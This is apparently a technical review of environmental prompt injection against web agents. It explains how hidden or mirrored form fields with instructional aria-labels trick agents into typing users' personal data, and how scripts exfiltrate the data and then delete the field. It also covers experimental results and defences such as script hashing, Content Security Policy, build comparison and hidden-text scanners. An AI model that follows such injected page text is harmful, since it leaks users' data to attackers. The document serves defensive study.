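# Defending web agents against injected page elements without human review, before and after a website goes live

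## How an injected page element takes data from a web agent

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates on a user's behalf. A user who asks one to book a flight or order a gift card might give it a name, an email address and a card number to fill in the forms. The agent runs on a large language model, which receives the user's request and the page's content together and cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can place text on the page can therefore try to steer the agent. Researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for placing instructions in content an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its user.

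Environmental injection is indirect prompt injection through page elements, such as input fields, that are made to fit the page on which the agent acts. The defining study, *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024), applied the idea to the theft of personal data and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) lists environment injection among six families of threat to AI agents. A page is contaminated if it contains an injection and clean otherwise.

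### How an agent reads a page and acts on it

A browser builds a tree of elements from a page's HTML, called the document object model (DOM), and draws the visible page from that tree. An agent receives the page in one or more forms, called page views. The HTML is the fullest view and includes much that never appears on screen. The accessibility tree is the browser's simplified description of the page, made for the screen readers that blind people use. It gives each element's role (such as link, button or text field) and label. A screenshot shows roughly what a person would see. Some agents work from plain text or Markdown instead.

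Which view of the page an agent uses depends largely on cost and the model's ability. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single form field for a weight in kilograms takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines of accessibility tree. *Read More, Think More* (2026) found, however, that stronger models completed more tasks when they had the HTML, while weaker ones often did worse with it. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 popular open-source web-agent projects and found that about 68% could work from a text view and about 40% from screenshots, with some supporting both. The browser agents described in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) receive a screenshot and a numbered list of the elements they can click or type into, each with its role and label.

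These views of the page can differ, and the attack depends on the difference. Web developers can give an element an "aria-label", a description for screen readers that appears in the HTML and the accessibility tree but not on the screen. They can also set an element's opacity from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). A field with zero opacity does not appear in a screenshot, but it is still in the DOM and an agent can still type into it. An agent that combines several views can do more, but *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) points out that each added view gives an attacker another way to reach the agent.

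After reading the page, the agent must pick an action. Liao and colleagues write this choice as a = π(s, T, A), where s is the current view of the page, T is the user's request, A is the list of actions so far, and π is the model's way of deciding. Each action consists of an element e, an operation o and a value v. To enter an email address, for instance, the agent picks the email field as e, "type" as o and the address as v.

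SeeAct, the agent they attacked, makes this choice in two stages, and this split explains most of the experimental results. In the first stage, action generation, the model receives only the screenshot and describes the next step in words, such as entering Columbus as the departure city. In the second, action grounding, it also receives the HTML and turns the description into the exact field and text.

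### The attack, on a gift-card page

Liao and colleagues illustrate the attack on a page from GameStop, a video-game retailer. A user asks the agent to buy a $25 digital gift card and supplies the recipient's name and email address. The attacker has added an invisible field near the genuine field for the recipient's name, with a short note presenting the invisible field as the correct place for that name. In the first stage, the agent sees a normal-looking screenshot and correctly decides to enter the name. In the second stage, it looks for the matching field in the HTML, finds two candidates, and types the name into the false one. It then continues to the email address as normal.

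The study covers two kinds of false element. Form injection adds a new HTML form that contains the note, either as text or in an aria-label. Mirror injection copies the genuine field, including its styling and naming, and puts the note in an auxiliary attribute such as the aria-label. A mirrored field is harder to tell from the real one because the two are so similar.

The data still has to leave the page, and an agent would not normally press a submit button on an invisible form. The attack therefore includes a script that monitors the false field, sends its contents to an outside server once typing has paused for a second, and then deletes the field. A check that runs after the agent has finished may therefore find no evidence of the attack on the live page.

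The attacker in this study does not know what the user has asked for or what the agent has done so far, so the injection has to work from the page alone. It also must not stop the agent from finishing its task, since a failed order might make the user suspicious. The attacker tries to get either one specific item of personal data or the user's entire request, which for a flight might reveal the dates, the route and an email address.

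### Two ways in, and an objection

To change a page's elements, an attacker needs some control over the code that builds it. Liao and colleagues consider two ways to get that control. In the first, an honest developer uses a contaminated library. Modern sites depend on shared packages of code written by outsiders, and whatever is in a package ends up in the page. As a precedent, they cite the backdoor in XZ, a library widely used on Linux systems, which went unnoticed for a time. XZ is unrelated to web pages, but its backdoor also spread through a shared package. In the second, the developer is malicious and slips the injection into a routine update for profit.

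*MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on attacks through images, argues that direct changes to a page's HTML are largely impractical for a realistic attacker. That is true of an outsider who can only post a review or buy an advertisement. Shapira and colleagues assume this kind of attacker, and their attacks use comments and advertisements instead of altered page code. The argument applies less to a supplier or an employee, who already has the access needed to change the HTML.

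An attacker with that access can already use a malicious script to copy whatever goes into the genuine name field, whether a person or an agent types it. Liao and colleagues accept this, but argue that attacking the agent can also expose the full request, which such a script cannot reach because the user gives it to the agent and nobody types it into the page. Later work shows more clearly that an attacker can also inject a field for data the genuine page never needed, and an agent that holds the data may supply it. For a single item such as a recipient's name, the attack is therefore mostly a new way to steal what a script could already copy, but the loss of information that would otherwise never have reached the page is specific to agents.

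### What the experiments found

Liao and colleagues took their test material from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks that people had written for 137 real websites. They selected 177 steps that involved personal data, first using two AI models and then by hand. They represented each step with a saved copy of the page at the moment when the agent had to act. They then ran SeeAct on GPT-4V from OpenAI and two open models from the Llava family, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. An attack counted as a success only if the agent chose the injected element and typed a value almost identical to the right one.

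The researchers tested three attacks at zero opacity, each at eight positions on the page: form injection with visible-type text, form injection with an aria-label, and mirror injection.

| Model | Correct steps on clean pages | Highest attack success rate | Average over positions: form (text) | Form (label) | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 70% | 45% | 44% | 38% |
| Llava, 72 billion | 55% | 49% | 35% | 22% | 18% |
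| Llava, 7 billion | 10% | 16% | 11% | 6% | 5% |

The 70% success rate that people quote is the attacker's best case, with a mirrored field directly above the genuine one and an agent using GPT-4V. Averaged over all models and methods, an injection worked 39% of the time just above the target, 23% just below it, and 6% at the very bottom of the page. Mirror injection was the most sensitive to position. Against GPT-4V, its success rate fell from 70% just above the target to 25% just below it and 4% at the bottom. Liao and colleagues suspect that the agent tends to choose the first plausible field in the page's code. Form injection varied less with position, so its averages in the table are higher even though its peak is lower.

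They also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the table gives some reason for caution. A model that cannot fill in a form properly cannot leak data properly either, so weak models look safer than they are. Dividing the highest attack success rate by the success rate on clean pages gives about 0.9 for both of the larger models. On that reading, the stronger model was no more easily deceived than the weaker one and leaked more only because it was better at filling in forms.

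Stealing the full request never worked with an invisible injection, on any model. The agents often chose the injected field, but they typed the ordinary value into it, such as a name or an address, because the first stage had already decided what to type and had seen only a normal screenshot. When Liao and colleagues raised the opacity slightly, so that the note was faintly visible, it also reached the first stage, and success against GPT-4V rose from 0% to as much as 16%. Both Llava models stayed at zero, probably because they were worse at reading faint text in an image. To steal the full request from this agent, an attacker therefore had to make the injection faintly visible, which helps a defender. That advantage depends on how SeeAct divides its work, and it would not apply to an agent that reads the HTML when it plans.

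The study tested single steps on saved pages, so it does not show how often an agent would leak something over a whole task on a live site. It also used models from 2023 and 2024, so its success rates show that the mechanism works but are weak evidence about the agents people use at the end of 2026.

### Newer agents

Wu and colleagues' study is the closest to an update. They adapted Liao and colleagues' pages into 158 injection tasks with a wider range of goals and hiding places, and ran them on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. SeeAct still did what the attacker wanted 49% of the time, and the other open-source agents did so 8% to 41% of the time. The rate was 17% for Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and 14% for Google's Gemini Computer Use, two commercial agents that both ran on the smaller, faster models in their families. The tasks differ too much from the originals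 to compare these figures with the 70%. Within the new tests, the software around the model made a large difference. Averaged over agents, the rates for the seven models ranged from 28% to 38%, a much narrower spread than the one between agents.

A defence that looks only for suspicious wording would miss some of the attacks that Wu and colleagues tested. Some of their test pages contained an unneeded field but no planted instruction, and these worked about as well as the rest. With SeeAct, the attacks succeeded 50% of the time without an instruction and 49% with one. One page for choosing courses included a credit-card field, which the agent could mistake for part of the task and fill in. From the agents' logs, Wu and colleagues infer that an explicit instruction sometimes triggers a model's safety training, whereas a plain field does not.

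The strongest recent models resist ordinary injections far better. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Without additional safeguards, Anthropic's latest models did what the attacker wanted in 0.09% of attempts on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 19%. The scenarios covered fraud, phishing and data theft in general, not false form fields in particular. The firm had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises after each failure using the target's responses, would be a harder test.

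### Why the defences cannot rest on human review

A person could inspect the page or approve each action before the agent takes it. Liao and colleagues give two reasons for seeking defences that don't need human review.

First, the injection may not be visible. The automatic injections in *EIA* sometimes left an odd white gap above a field, which an attentive person could notice. But *EIA* also fitted injections to pages from five real sites, including Amazon and United Airlines, so closely that the pages looked the same as before or nearly the same. SeeAct leaked the data on four of the five. In the conference slides for *EIA*, Liao (2025) put two pages side by side and asked the audience which one was contaminated.

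The second reason is that watching the agent defeats the purpose of delegating to it. Liao and colleagues suggest closer supervision for tasks that involve personal data, but they also give the example of a user who books a flight through an agent while driving, when close supervision is impractical. Shapira and colleagues assume that users hand over a task and do not follow it step by step. This assumption seems right, since agents are sold as a way to get tasks done without the user being present.

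People who review agents' work miss a great deal. Most of the measurements come from coding, where the reviewer at least has the evidence on screen. In the largest study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result, but other groups have found much the same. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers code from an agent that contained errors the supplied tests did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71. In 79% of the misses with a confidence rating,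 they were confident or very confident that the work was correct.

Users miss deliberate deception at least as often as accidental error. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents on tasks such as screening job applicants and handling email. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% identified the attack. Part of the problem is how approval prompts look and how many there are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage agents had done to users' files, and counted user review as a contributing factor in 105 of them. In most of those cases, the user had switched the prompts off. In others, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do.

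The best evidence in favour of human review is also the closest to web browsing. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared people working alone on manipulative web pages with people supervising a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent on the same kinds of page. With supervision, the avoidance rate rose for ten of the sixteen manipulative designs, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. For pages that pressed the user to disclose information, it rose from 25% to 50%. Supervision helped largely because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on what the agent was doing and noticed fewer of the manipulations around it. The manipulations in the study were visible to people. When an injected field is invisible, the agent appears to be filling in the recipient's name, as it should.

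A confirmation step still has some value, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. But people catch problems inconsistently even when the problems are visible. People supervising Operator avoided 13 of the 16 manipulative designs at least 80% of the time, while most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Confirmation is therefore a weak defense against a field that nobody can see.

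### Who can act, and how to measure the result

Two parties can defend against injected elements without human review. The site operator builds and serves the website, and the agent developer builds the agent or the browser it runs in. Their options depend on whether a version of the site has gone live.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Control what code enters the site; scan the finished pages | Watch the live pages for elements that do not belong |
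| Agent developer | Train the agent and test it on simulated contaminated pages | Filter what the agent reads; check its actions; limit where personal data can go |

The website's operator knows what the page is supposed to contain, and the agent developer's software has the user's request, but neither normally has both. The developer also cannot rely on the operator, because in one of the two ways an attacker can inject an element, the attacker works for the operator.

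The malware scanner VirusTotal flagged none of Liao and colleagues' pages. They expected keyword and opacity filters to fail or to break legitimate pages. Warnings in the agent's instructions barely changed the attack's success rate. After leaking the data, the agent usually continued its task normally, so its behaviour did not reveal the leak.

To compare better measures one needs a few rates. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. As the table of models suggested, it flatters clumsy agents. Wu and colleagues correct for this by pairing each attack with a harmless version of the same task. If the attack fails and the agent also fails the harmless version, they call it a capability failure and leave it out:

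attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ (all attempts − capability failures)

Suppose 30 of 100 attacks succeed and 20 of the others are capability failures. The simple success rate is 30%. The corrected rate excludes the capability failures, so it is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5%. The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Liao and colleagues count each step as an attempt, and a task with six form fields gives the attacker up to six chances.

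A detector, which sorts pages into clean and contaminated, is judged by two rates. Its miss rate is the share of contaminated pages that it passes as clean. Many papers give recall instead, which is one minus the miss rate. Its false alarm rate is the share of clean pages that it flags, and even a low rate can produce many false alarms because nearly all pages are clean. Suppose 100 of a million pages are contaminated, and a detector has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the contaminated pages and flags 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. Having a person sort through those flags would bring back human review. A detector meant to work alone therefore has to block or remove what it flags, which in this example would damage about 10,000 clean pages.

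## Keeping injected elements out of a site before release

A site operator decides what goes into each page, and can keep many injected elements out before the first visitor arrives. The difficulty is that most commercial pages have several suppliers. The operator's developers write some of the code, and packages from outsiders supply more. When the page opens, the browser fetches further scripts and advertisements from other companies, and customers may have added reviews or comments. An operator can deal with these in order:

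1. List every source of markup and script on each page, starting with the pages that ask for personal data.
2. Fix each package at a known version, and verify its files at every build.
3. Do the same for scripts that the browser fetches from other companies.
4. Strip form fields and hidden labels from anything users post, and confine advertisements to frames.
5. Open each page of a new build in an automated browser, and stop the release if an input field has appeared without explanation.
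6. Send a policy with each page that limits which outside hosts the browser may contact.

### The Optimizely attack

The list in step 1 has to cover more than the operator's own code, as an attack in November 2026 showed. Optimizely sells a tool for testing different versions of a web page on visitors. Its customers' pages load a script, called a snippet, which has an optional field for the customer's own code. On 16 November an attacker put malicious code into that field for many customers at once. Helme (2026), in *World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely*, found it in 188 snippets belonging to 178 organisations, including the BBC, Zoom and HSBC. The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's and copied payment card details. It first appeared at 04:21 UTC, and the mass cleanup began more than 16 hours later, according to The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely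 Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026). Southern (2026) reports in *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware* that the company blamed a flaw in its signup process.

This was ordinary malware that did not target web agents, but a script that can rewrite a wallet address can just as easily add a form field. The attack also weakens the objection in *MIRAGE* that changing a page's HTML is impractical for a realistic attacker, because this attacker could change the pages of 178 organisations through one supplier.

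Many of the victims seem to have had no record of what their pages had been running. *Get The Evidence Before The Attack* (Helme, 2026) reports that in the hours after the attack, some asked Report URI, the script-monitoring company for which Helme writes, for copies of the evidence it had collected. A useful list therefore includes each script's address, its owner, the pages that load it and a dated copy of the file.

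### Packages

Most JavaScript developers get their packages from npm, a public registry. Their tools can write a lockfile, which records the exact version and a hash of every package, including the packages that other packages need. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. An operator can set the build to install only what the lockfile lists and to fail if a hash doesn't match.

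Pinning versions in this way addresses the largest part of the risk, which is a malicious new version of a package that developers already trust. A pinned build does not pick up new versions automatically. Researchers at the data company Databricks examined about 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. Legitimate packages that attackers had taken over made up only 7% of them but more than 99% of the recorded download exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study*.

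SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) describes a version, published on 11 July 2026, that ran a script during installation to collect cloud credentials and browser data. Pinning the build to an earlier version or blocking install scripts would have prevented this. Blocking install scripts is not enough on its own, though. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) describes a package that used no install scripts and put its malicious code in the part that runs later.

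A lockfile can also keep a malicious version in place. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who had been publishing malicious packages since August 2023. Anyone who pinned one of those packages from the start would have kept it. The time to check a package is when it first enters the lockfile or changes version, by building the site with it and looking for new fields as in step 5.

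### Scripts from other companies

Pinning packages would not have stopped the Optimizely attack, because the browser fetches the snippet when the page opens, so the snippet never passes through the customer's build. Helme (2026), in *Reflecting on the Optimizely Incident and Why We Keep Failing*, contrasts this with code that organisations run on their own servers, which usually goes through automated tests, a security review and another developer's approval. For an outside script, they add one tag to the page and the browser runs whatever it receives.

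Subresource Integrity extends the hash check to these scripts. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, defines it in *Subresource Integrity* (2026). The developer computes a hash of the approved file and puts it in the "integrity" attribute of the tag that loads the file. When a visitor opens the page, the browser downloads the file, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the tag. If they differ, the browser refuses to run the file and treats the download as failed.

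The check applies only to scripts and to linked files such as style sheets. If a tag has no hash, or only one in a format the browser does not recognise, the browser accepts the file. An operator can close that gap with the Integrity-Policy header, which makes the browser block any external script without a hash. But the header only requires a hash to be present, so a malicious script already running could supply its own. Content Security Policy, covered below, can restrict scripts to a list of approved hashes.

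A hash would have stopped the altered Optimizely snippets, including those in which the attacker encoded the malicious address to hide it from a text search. It would also have blocked the genuine snippet after every ordinary update, because the file changes whenever a customer changes a setting, according to The Hacker News. Helme says scripts that change like this are one of the biggest points of resistance among the companies he works with.

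Hashes work better for scripts with fixed versions. In March 2026 attackers took over the domain of AppsFlyer, a marketing analytics company, and served an altered copy of its script from the genuine address. cside's *AppsFlyer Web SDK supply-chain compromise* (2026) reports that cside logged a change in the file's hash days before the attack became public. cside sells script monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but a browser checking the file against the approved hash would have rejected the altered copy.

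For a script that has to change, the operator can serve a saved copy from its own site and update it only through a normal release. This works only if the copy is frozen between releases. Some Optimizely customers served the snippet from their own domains, but its content still came live from the same Optimizely project, so the attack reached them too. Alternatively, the operator can leave such scripts off pages that collect personal data. The drawback is commercial, since a checkout page is one of the pages a shop most wants to test.

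### User posts and advertisements

Sites that display user posts usually pass them through a sanitiser, which removes anything that could run as code. An ordinary sentence addressed to an agent gets through because the browser reads it as plain text. A browser's parser is always in some context, such as plain text, an attribute value, or script. Kalantari, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Context-Auditor* that conventional injection attacks all happen because the attacker's input makes the parser switch to a context the developer did not intend. For example, a comment that contains a script tag moves the parser from text to script.

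Their tool looks for those switches. In their tests it blocked every attack of the kinds they tried, including some that use no script, and it raised almost no false alarms on the 1,000 most popular websites. But a sentence about where to type a name would cause no switch, because it stays text in a review and stays an attribute value in an aria-label. The browser handles it correctly, and it does harm only when a language model reads it as an instruction, so a better sanitiser of the same type would not help.

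The operator can still prevent a post from adding a form field to accompany the injected sentence. The safest rule is to treat posts as plain text, so that the browser displays any tags in them as characters. If users need formatting, the sanitiser can allow a short list of elements, such as bold type and links, and remove everything else. Its default settings may allow too much for this purpose. DOMPurify, a widely used sanitiser, keeps form fields and aria attributes unless the operator turns them off, because neither can run code.

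Liao and colleagues warn against ignoring labels across a whole page, because labels tell an agent what the page's controls do. That objection hardly applies to a product review, which has no controls. Ignoring labels in a review still leaves the visible sentence, which the wording checks in the next section are meant to catch.

Advertisements change from one visit to the next, so the operator cannot approve them in advance. Operators usually load each one in a frame from a different host, because the browser then prevents its code from altering the surrounding page. An agent may still read what the frame contains. Many shops also use this separation to protect the card-number field from the rest of the page, by putting it in the payment company's frame. Singh (2026), in *OPTIMJACK and Optimizely*, points out that this protects the fields inside the frame but not the page around it. An attacker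 could add a second card field outside the frame, and an agent might fill it in.

### Comparing each build with the last

Comparing a page with its previous version can reveal an injected field, even an invisible and politely worded one, because the field is new. This check doesn't depend on the field's wording or appearance.

The build system starts the new version on a test server and opens each page in an automated browser, using the same test data every time. It waits for the scripts to run, because a package can add a field that is not in the original HTML. It then lists every element in the DOM that accepts typing, with its name, type and label, and compares this list with the one from the last approved release.

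Sites also add fields for legitimate reasons, so the system needs a rule for which ones to accept. One automatic rule is to accept a field only if it matches an input that the server code takes and that no other field already supplies. The code that processes a gift-card order, for example, takes a fixed set of inputs, such as the recipient's name and email address. A mirrored copy of the name field would fail because the page already has a field for the name. The card-number field on a course page in Wu and colleagues' tests would fail because the server takes no card number there. Some legitimate fields, such as a box that filters a list already on the page, never send data to the server, so the operator would have to declare them or accept false alarms.

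Liao and colleagues did not test this kind of comparison, so the argument for it relies on how their injections work, not on a measured miss rate. The comparison would miss contamination that was already in the first approved version, because later versions would match it. It also covers only what appears during the test, so it would have missed the Optimizely attack, in which the script changed without any release by the affected sites. Catching later changes requires monitoring the live site.

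### Limiting where the page can send data

Content Security Policy is a list of rules that a server sends with a page and the browser enforces. Each rule, called a directive, names the hosts from which the page may load a certain type of content or to which it may send data. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) describes the policy as "not intended as a first line of defense" and recommends it as an additional layer. A policy can stop the attacker's script from loading or the stolen data from leaving, but no directive keeps an input field off a page.

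Suppose a shop's payment page needs only its own server and a payment service at api.pay.example. A contaminated package in the shop's own code adds an invisible card-number field, and a script sends whatever the agent types there to collector.example. The shop could send this policy:

```
default-src 'none'; script-src 'self'; style-src 'self';
img-src 'self'; connect-src 'self' api.pay.example;
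form-action 'self'; base-uri 'none'; webrtc 'block'
```

The word 'self' means the shop's own site. The malicious script runs because it arrives as part of the shop's code, which script-src allows. The agent may well type the card number into the false field. What happens to the number then depends on how the script tries to send it.

| Route to collector.example | Directive that stops it | Limit |
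|---|---|---|
| Background request from a script | connect-src | Does not cover WebRTC |
| Request for an image, with the data in its address | img-src | Fails if the policy allows images from any host |
| Submission of a form | form-action | Default-src does not cover it |
| WebRTC, a direct connection between browsers | webrtc | Needs a browser that supports the directive |
| Moving the whole page to an outside address | None | Interrupts the agent's task |

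The third row is easy to get wrong because default-src supplies a fallback for directives that control loading and background connections, but not for form-action. A policy that consists only of a strict default-src therefore leaves form submissions unrestricted. According to *form-action*, a guide from CentralCSP, which sells policy monitoring, Chrome and Safari check the address to which a form is redirected, while Firefox checks only the first address. The point about WebRTC comes from the company's *connect-src* guide.

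Even with the full policy, a script can still send data to an attacker in two ways. The form-action directive applies only to form submissions, so a script can move the page to an outside address with the data attached. That would probably break the user's task, which the attacker in Liao and colleagues' study wants to avoid. A less noticeable way is to use a permitted host. If the shop allowed an analytics service on which the attacker also had an account, the script could send the data there without violating the policy. Keeping the list of permitted hosts short on payment pages therefore protects data better than adding more rules to the policy.

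In the Optimizely attack, listing Optimizely as a trusted host gave no protection alone, because the malicious code came from that host. But most of the altered snippets then fetched a second script from the attacker's server. Owen (2026), in *What the Optimizely snippet attack means for you*, reports that the only sites to stop the attack were those whose policies blocked scripts from unlisted hosts. One version of the snippet carried a full copy of the malware in case the second script was blocked. It ran that copy by turning text into code, which browsers also block unless the policy permits it.

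The 'strict-dynamic' setting, which many policies include, would have undone this protection. It lets an approved script load others from any host, so the operator doesn't have to list them all. Under W3C's rules, an approved Optimizely snippet could then have fetched the attacker's script. The setting works well against outsiders who inject code through a comment, but not against a supplier that the site already trusts.

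### When the developer is the attacker

Sanitising only addresses content posted by outsiders, so it does not stop either of the attack routes Liao and colleagues describe, a contaminated supplier or a malicious developer. The other measures work much better against a contaminated supplier than against a malicious developer who controls the build and the policy.

| Measure | Contaminated package or script | Malicious developer |
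|---|---|---|
| Pinned packages | Keeps out a bad new version | Writes the injection directly |
| Subresource Integrity | Rejects a changed file | Updates the hash |
| Comparing builds | Finds fields that appear in the test | Approves the new field |
| Content Security Policy | Blocks unlisted hosts | Adds the host to the list |

The entries in the last column apply when one person can change both the page and the check on it. Separation of duties prevents this by giving someone else control of the checks.

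A page can have several Content Security Policies at once, and the browser enforces all of them. As W3C explains, adding a policy can only restrict the page further. A security team can therefore add its own policy at a server in front of the site that the page's developers can't access. If a developer then adds collector.example to the site's policy, the browser still blocks requests to that domain because the security team's policy doesn't allow them.

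The same division works for fields. If one team owns the page and another owns the server's list of expected items, a developer who adds an unexplained field cannot make the build accept it. The build should run on a system that takes code only from the shared repository and has rules the page's developers cannot edit. Otherwise a developer could submit clean code and release something different. In the XZ case, part of the attack was in the released files but not in the public source code. An independent rebuild can expose such a difference.

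Approval by a second developer also helps, because a field hidden on the page is still visible in the code. But Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment showed that reviewers miss too much for approval to replace an automatic check.

These controls also protect honest developers whose accounts have been stolen. The jscrambler malware collected the kind of credentials that would let an outsider act as a trusted employee, and separating duties limits what any one account can do. The controls don't help on a site that one person runs or whose owner is the attacker, so an agent that visits such a site has to rely on its own defences.

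## Scanning pages for hidden elements and suspicious wording

A scanner looks for content that visitors cannot see and for wording aimed at an AI system. Comparing builds can reveal a new field only if an earlier version of the page was clean, but a scanner needs no earlier version. An operator can therefore use one on a site's first release, and an agent developer can run the same tests on other people's sites.

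Ordinary malware scanners don't look for hidden elements or suspicious wording. VirusTotal, which checks files and web addresses with dozens of security products, flagged none of Liao and colleagues' pages, whether the injections were invisible or faintly visible. Liao and colleagues attribute this to such tools looking for harmful code, whereas their injections consist largely of innocent-looking English. The attack does need a script to send the stolen data away, but many legitimate scripts also read a form field and send its contents to a server. The test dates from 2024 and the products may have improved since, but a tool that looks for harmful code is still unlikely to flag a sentence about where to type a name.

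### How a scanner examines a page

A scanner built for this purpose works through each page in order:

1. Open the page in a headless browser, which is a real browser that runs without a window under a program's control. Save the HTTP headers, the lines of information that a server sends ahead of the page.
2. Wait for the page's scripts to finish.
3. Go through every element that contains text or accepts input, including those inside frames, and read its computed style, which is the combined result of all the style rules that apply to it.
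4. Test whether a person could see the element.
5. Make a separate list of text that browsers never draw on the page, such as headers, comments, metadata and aria-labels.
6. Search both sets of text for suspicious wording, and check each field that accepts typing against the visible fields.

The fourth step takes the most work because CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance, offers many ways to hide something. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions to AI systems. When they found one in an ordinary page element, they loaded the page in headless Chrome, waited 30 seconds and recorded how the page hid it.

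| How the page hides the text | What the scanner tests | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and background in similar colours | Contrast ratio below 4.5 | 2,397 | 54 |
| Another element on top | Which element is uppermost at that point | 1,860 | 37 |
| Outside the visible window | Position relative to the window | 1,802 | 131 |
| Tiny text | Font size of 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 |
| Tiny element | Width or height of 1 pixel or less | 851 | 27 |
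| Not displayed | The CSS display and visibility settings | 281 | 18 |
| Clipped or masked | The CSS clipping settings | 108 | 9 |
| Stacked behind the page | Negative stacking order | 29 | 3 |
| Transparent | Opacity of 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Moved far off the page | Large negative offset or indent | 20 | 5 |

The counts overlap because pages often combine techniques. They total 8,726 for 2,703 hidden injections, an average of about three techniques each. A scanner that misses one sign will therefore often find another.

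Several of these tests need care. The contrast ratio compares the luminance of the lighter colour, L₁, with that of the darker one, L₂, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white:

contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) ÷ (L₂ + 0.05)

The contrast ratio between text and background runs from 1 for identical colours to 21 for black on white. Accessibility guidelines set 4.5 as the minimum for comfortable reading, so a test with that threshold also flags text that is pale but not hidden. A common mid-grey on white scores 4.48 and fails, although anyone with normal sight can read it.

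Checks for hidden elements can also flag legitimate content. Everything below the first screen is outside the window until the visitor scrolls, so the scanner has to measure positions against the whole page or scroll as it goes. The test for covered text flags most of a page if a cookie banner is open. Tiny and clipped elements are often legitimate too, because many sites use them for text meant only for screen readers, such as a link that skips the menu.

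A container with an opacity of 0 hides everything inside it, but the elements inside keep their own opacity value of 1. A scanner that reads only each element's own value will miss these hidden elements, so it also has to check every container that encloses them.

In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) found that a short list of rules stops few attacks. The first layer of their defence is a browser filter, whose prototype uses fixed rules to flag text with an opacity below 0.1 or a font size near zero. On its own, the filter stopped 89 attacks, or 13.1% of the test set. Many of the others relied on persuasive wording and were not hidden, so a visibility test could not be expected to stop them. But about 240 of the attacks used CSS to hide, and the filter stopped at most 37% of those. Some used stacking order, for which the filter had no rule.

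One test can also catch an element that another test's threshold misses. In the faintly visible version of their attack, Liao and colleagues set the opacity to 0.2, which is above Lan and Kaul's limit. But black text at that opacity on a white page looks light grey, with a contrast ratio of about 1.6. A scanner that calculates contrast from the colours the browser finally draws would flag it easily.

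### Text that never appears on the screen

The list in step 5 is necessary because different tools pass different parts of a page to a model. In September 2026 Saxton put six instructions for AI assistants in a fake council page about bin collections. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) reports that text extraction dropped two of them: one in an HTML comment and one in an image description. The other four came through as ordinary page text, although a visitor could not see three of them: one was in a block that the browser did not display, one was white text on a white background and one was in a one-pixel element. This kind of extractor reads the HTML without applying the page's styles. An agent that receives the full HTML would get all six instructions.

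The scanner in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) reads page metadata, the fallback text for browsers without scripts, and unused HTML templates, in addition to comments, image descriptions and aria-labels. It also looks for Unicode tag characters, which browsers don't display but a language model may still read as letters.

For form fields, the aria-label matters most, because Liao and colleagues put their note there. The scanner has to read it even when the element itself is visible. Since every aria-label is invisible, the scanner can identify a suspicious one only by its content.

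### What a search of the web found

Khodayari and colleagues provide the best evidence of what such a scanner would find on real sites. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 24.8 million hosts. They took the phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then added variants with different verbs and nouns. They used the Aho–Corasick algorithm to check each page for all the phrases in a single pass. They also added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet.

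A matching phrase may simply be part of an article about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped matches with the same phrase, surroundings and position. Two reviewers then judged whether the text in each group worked as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

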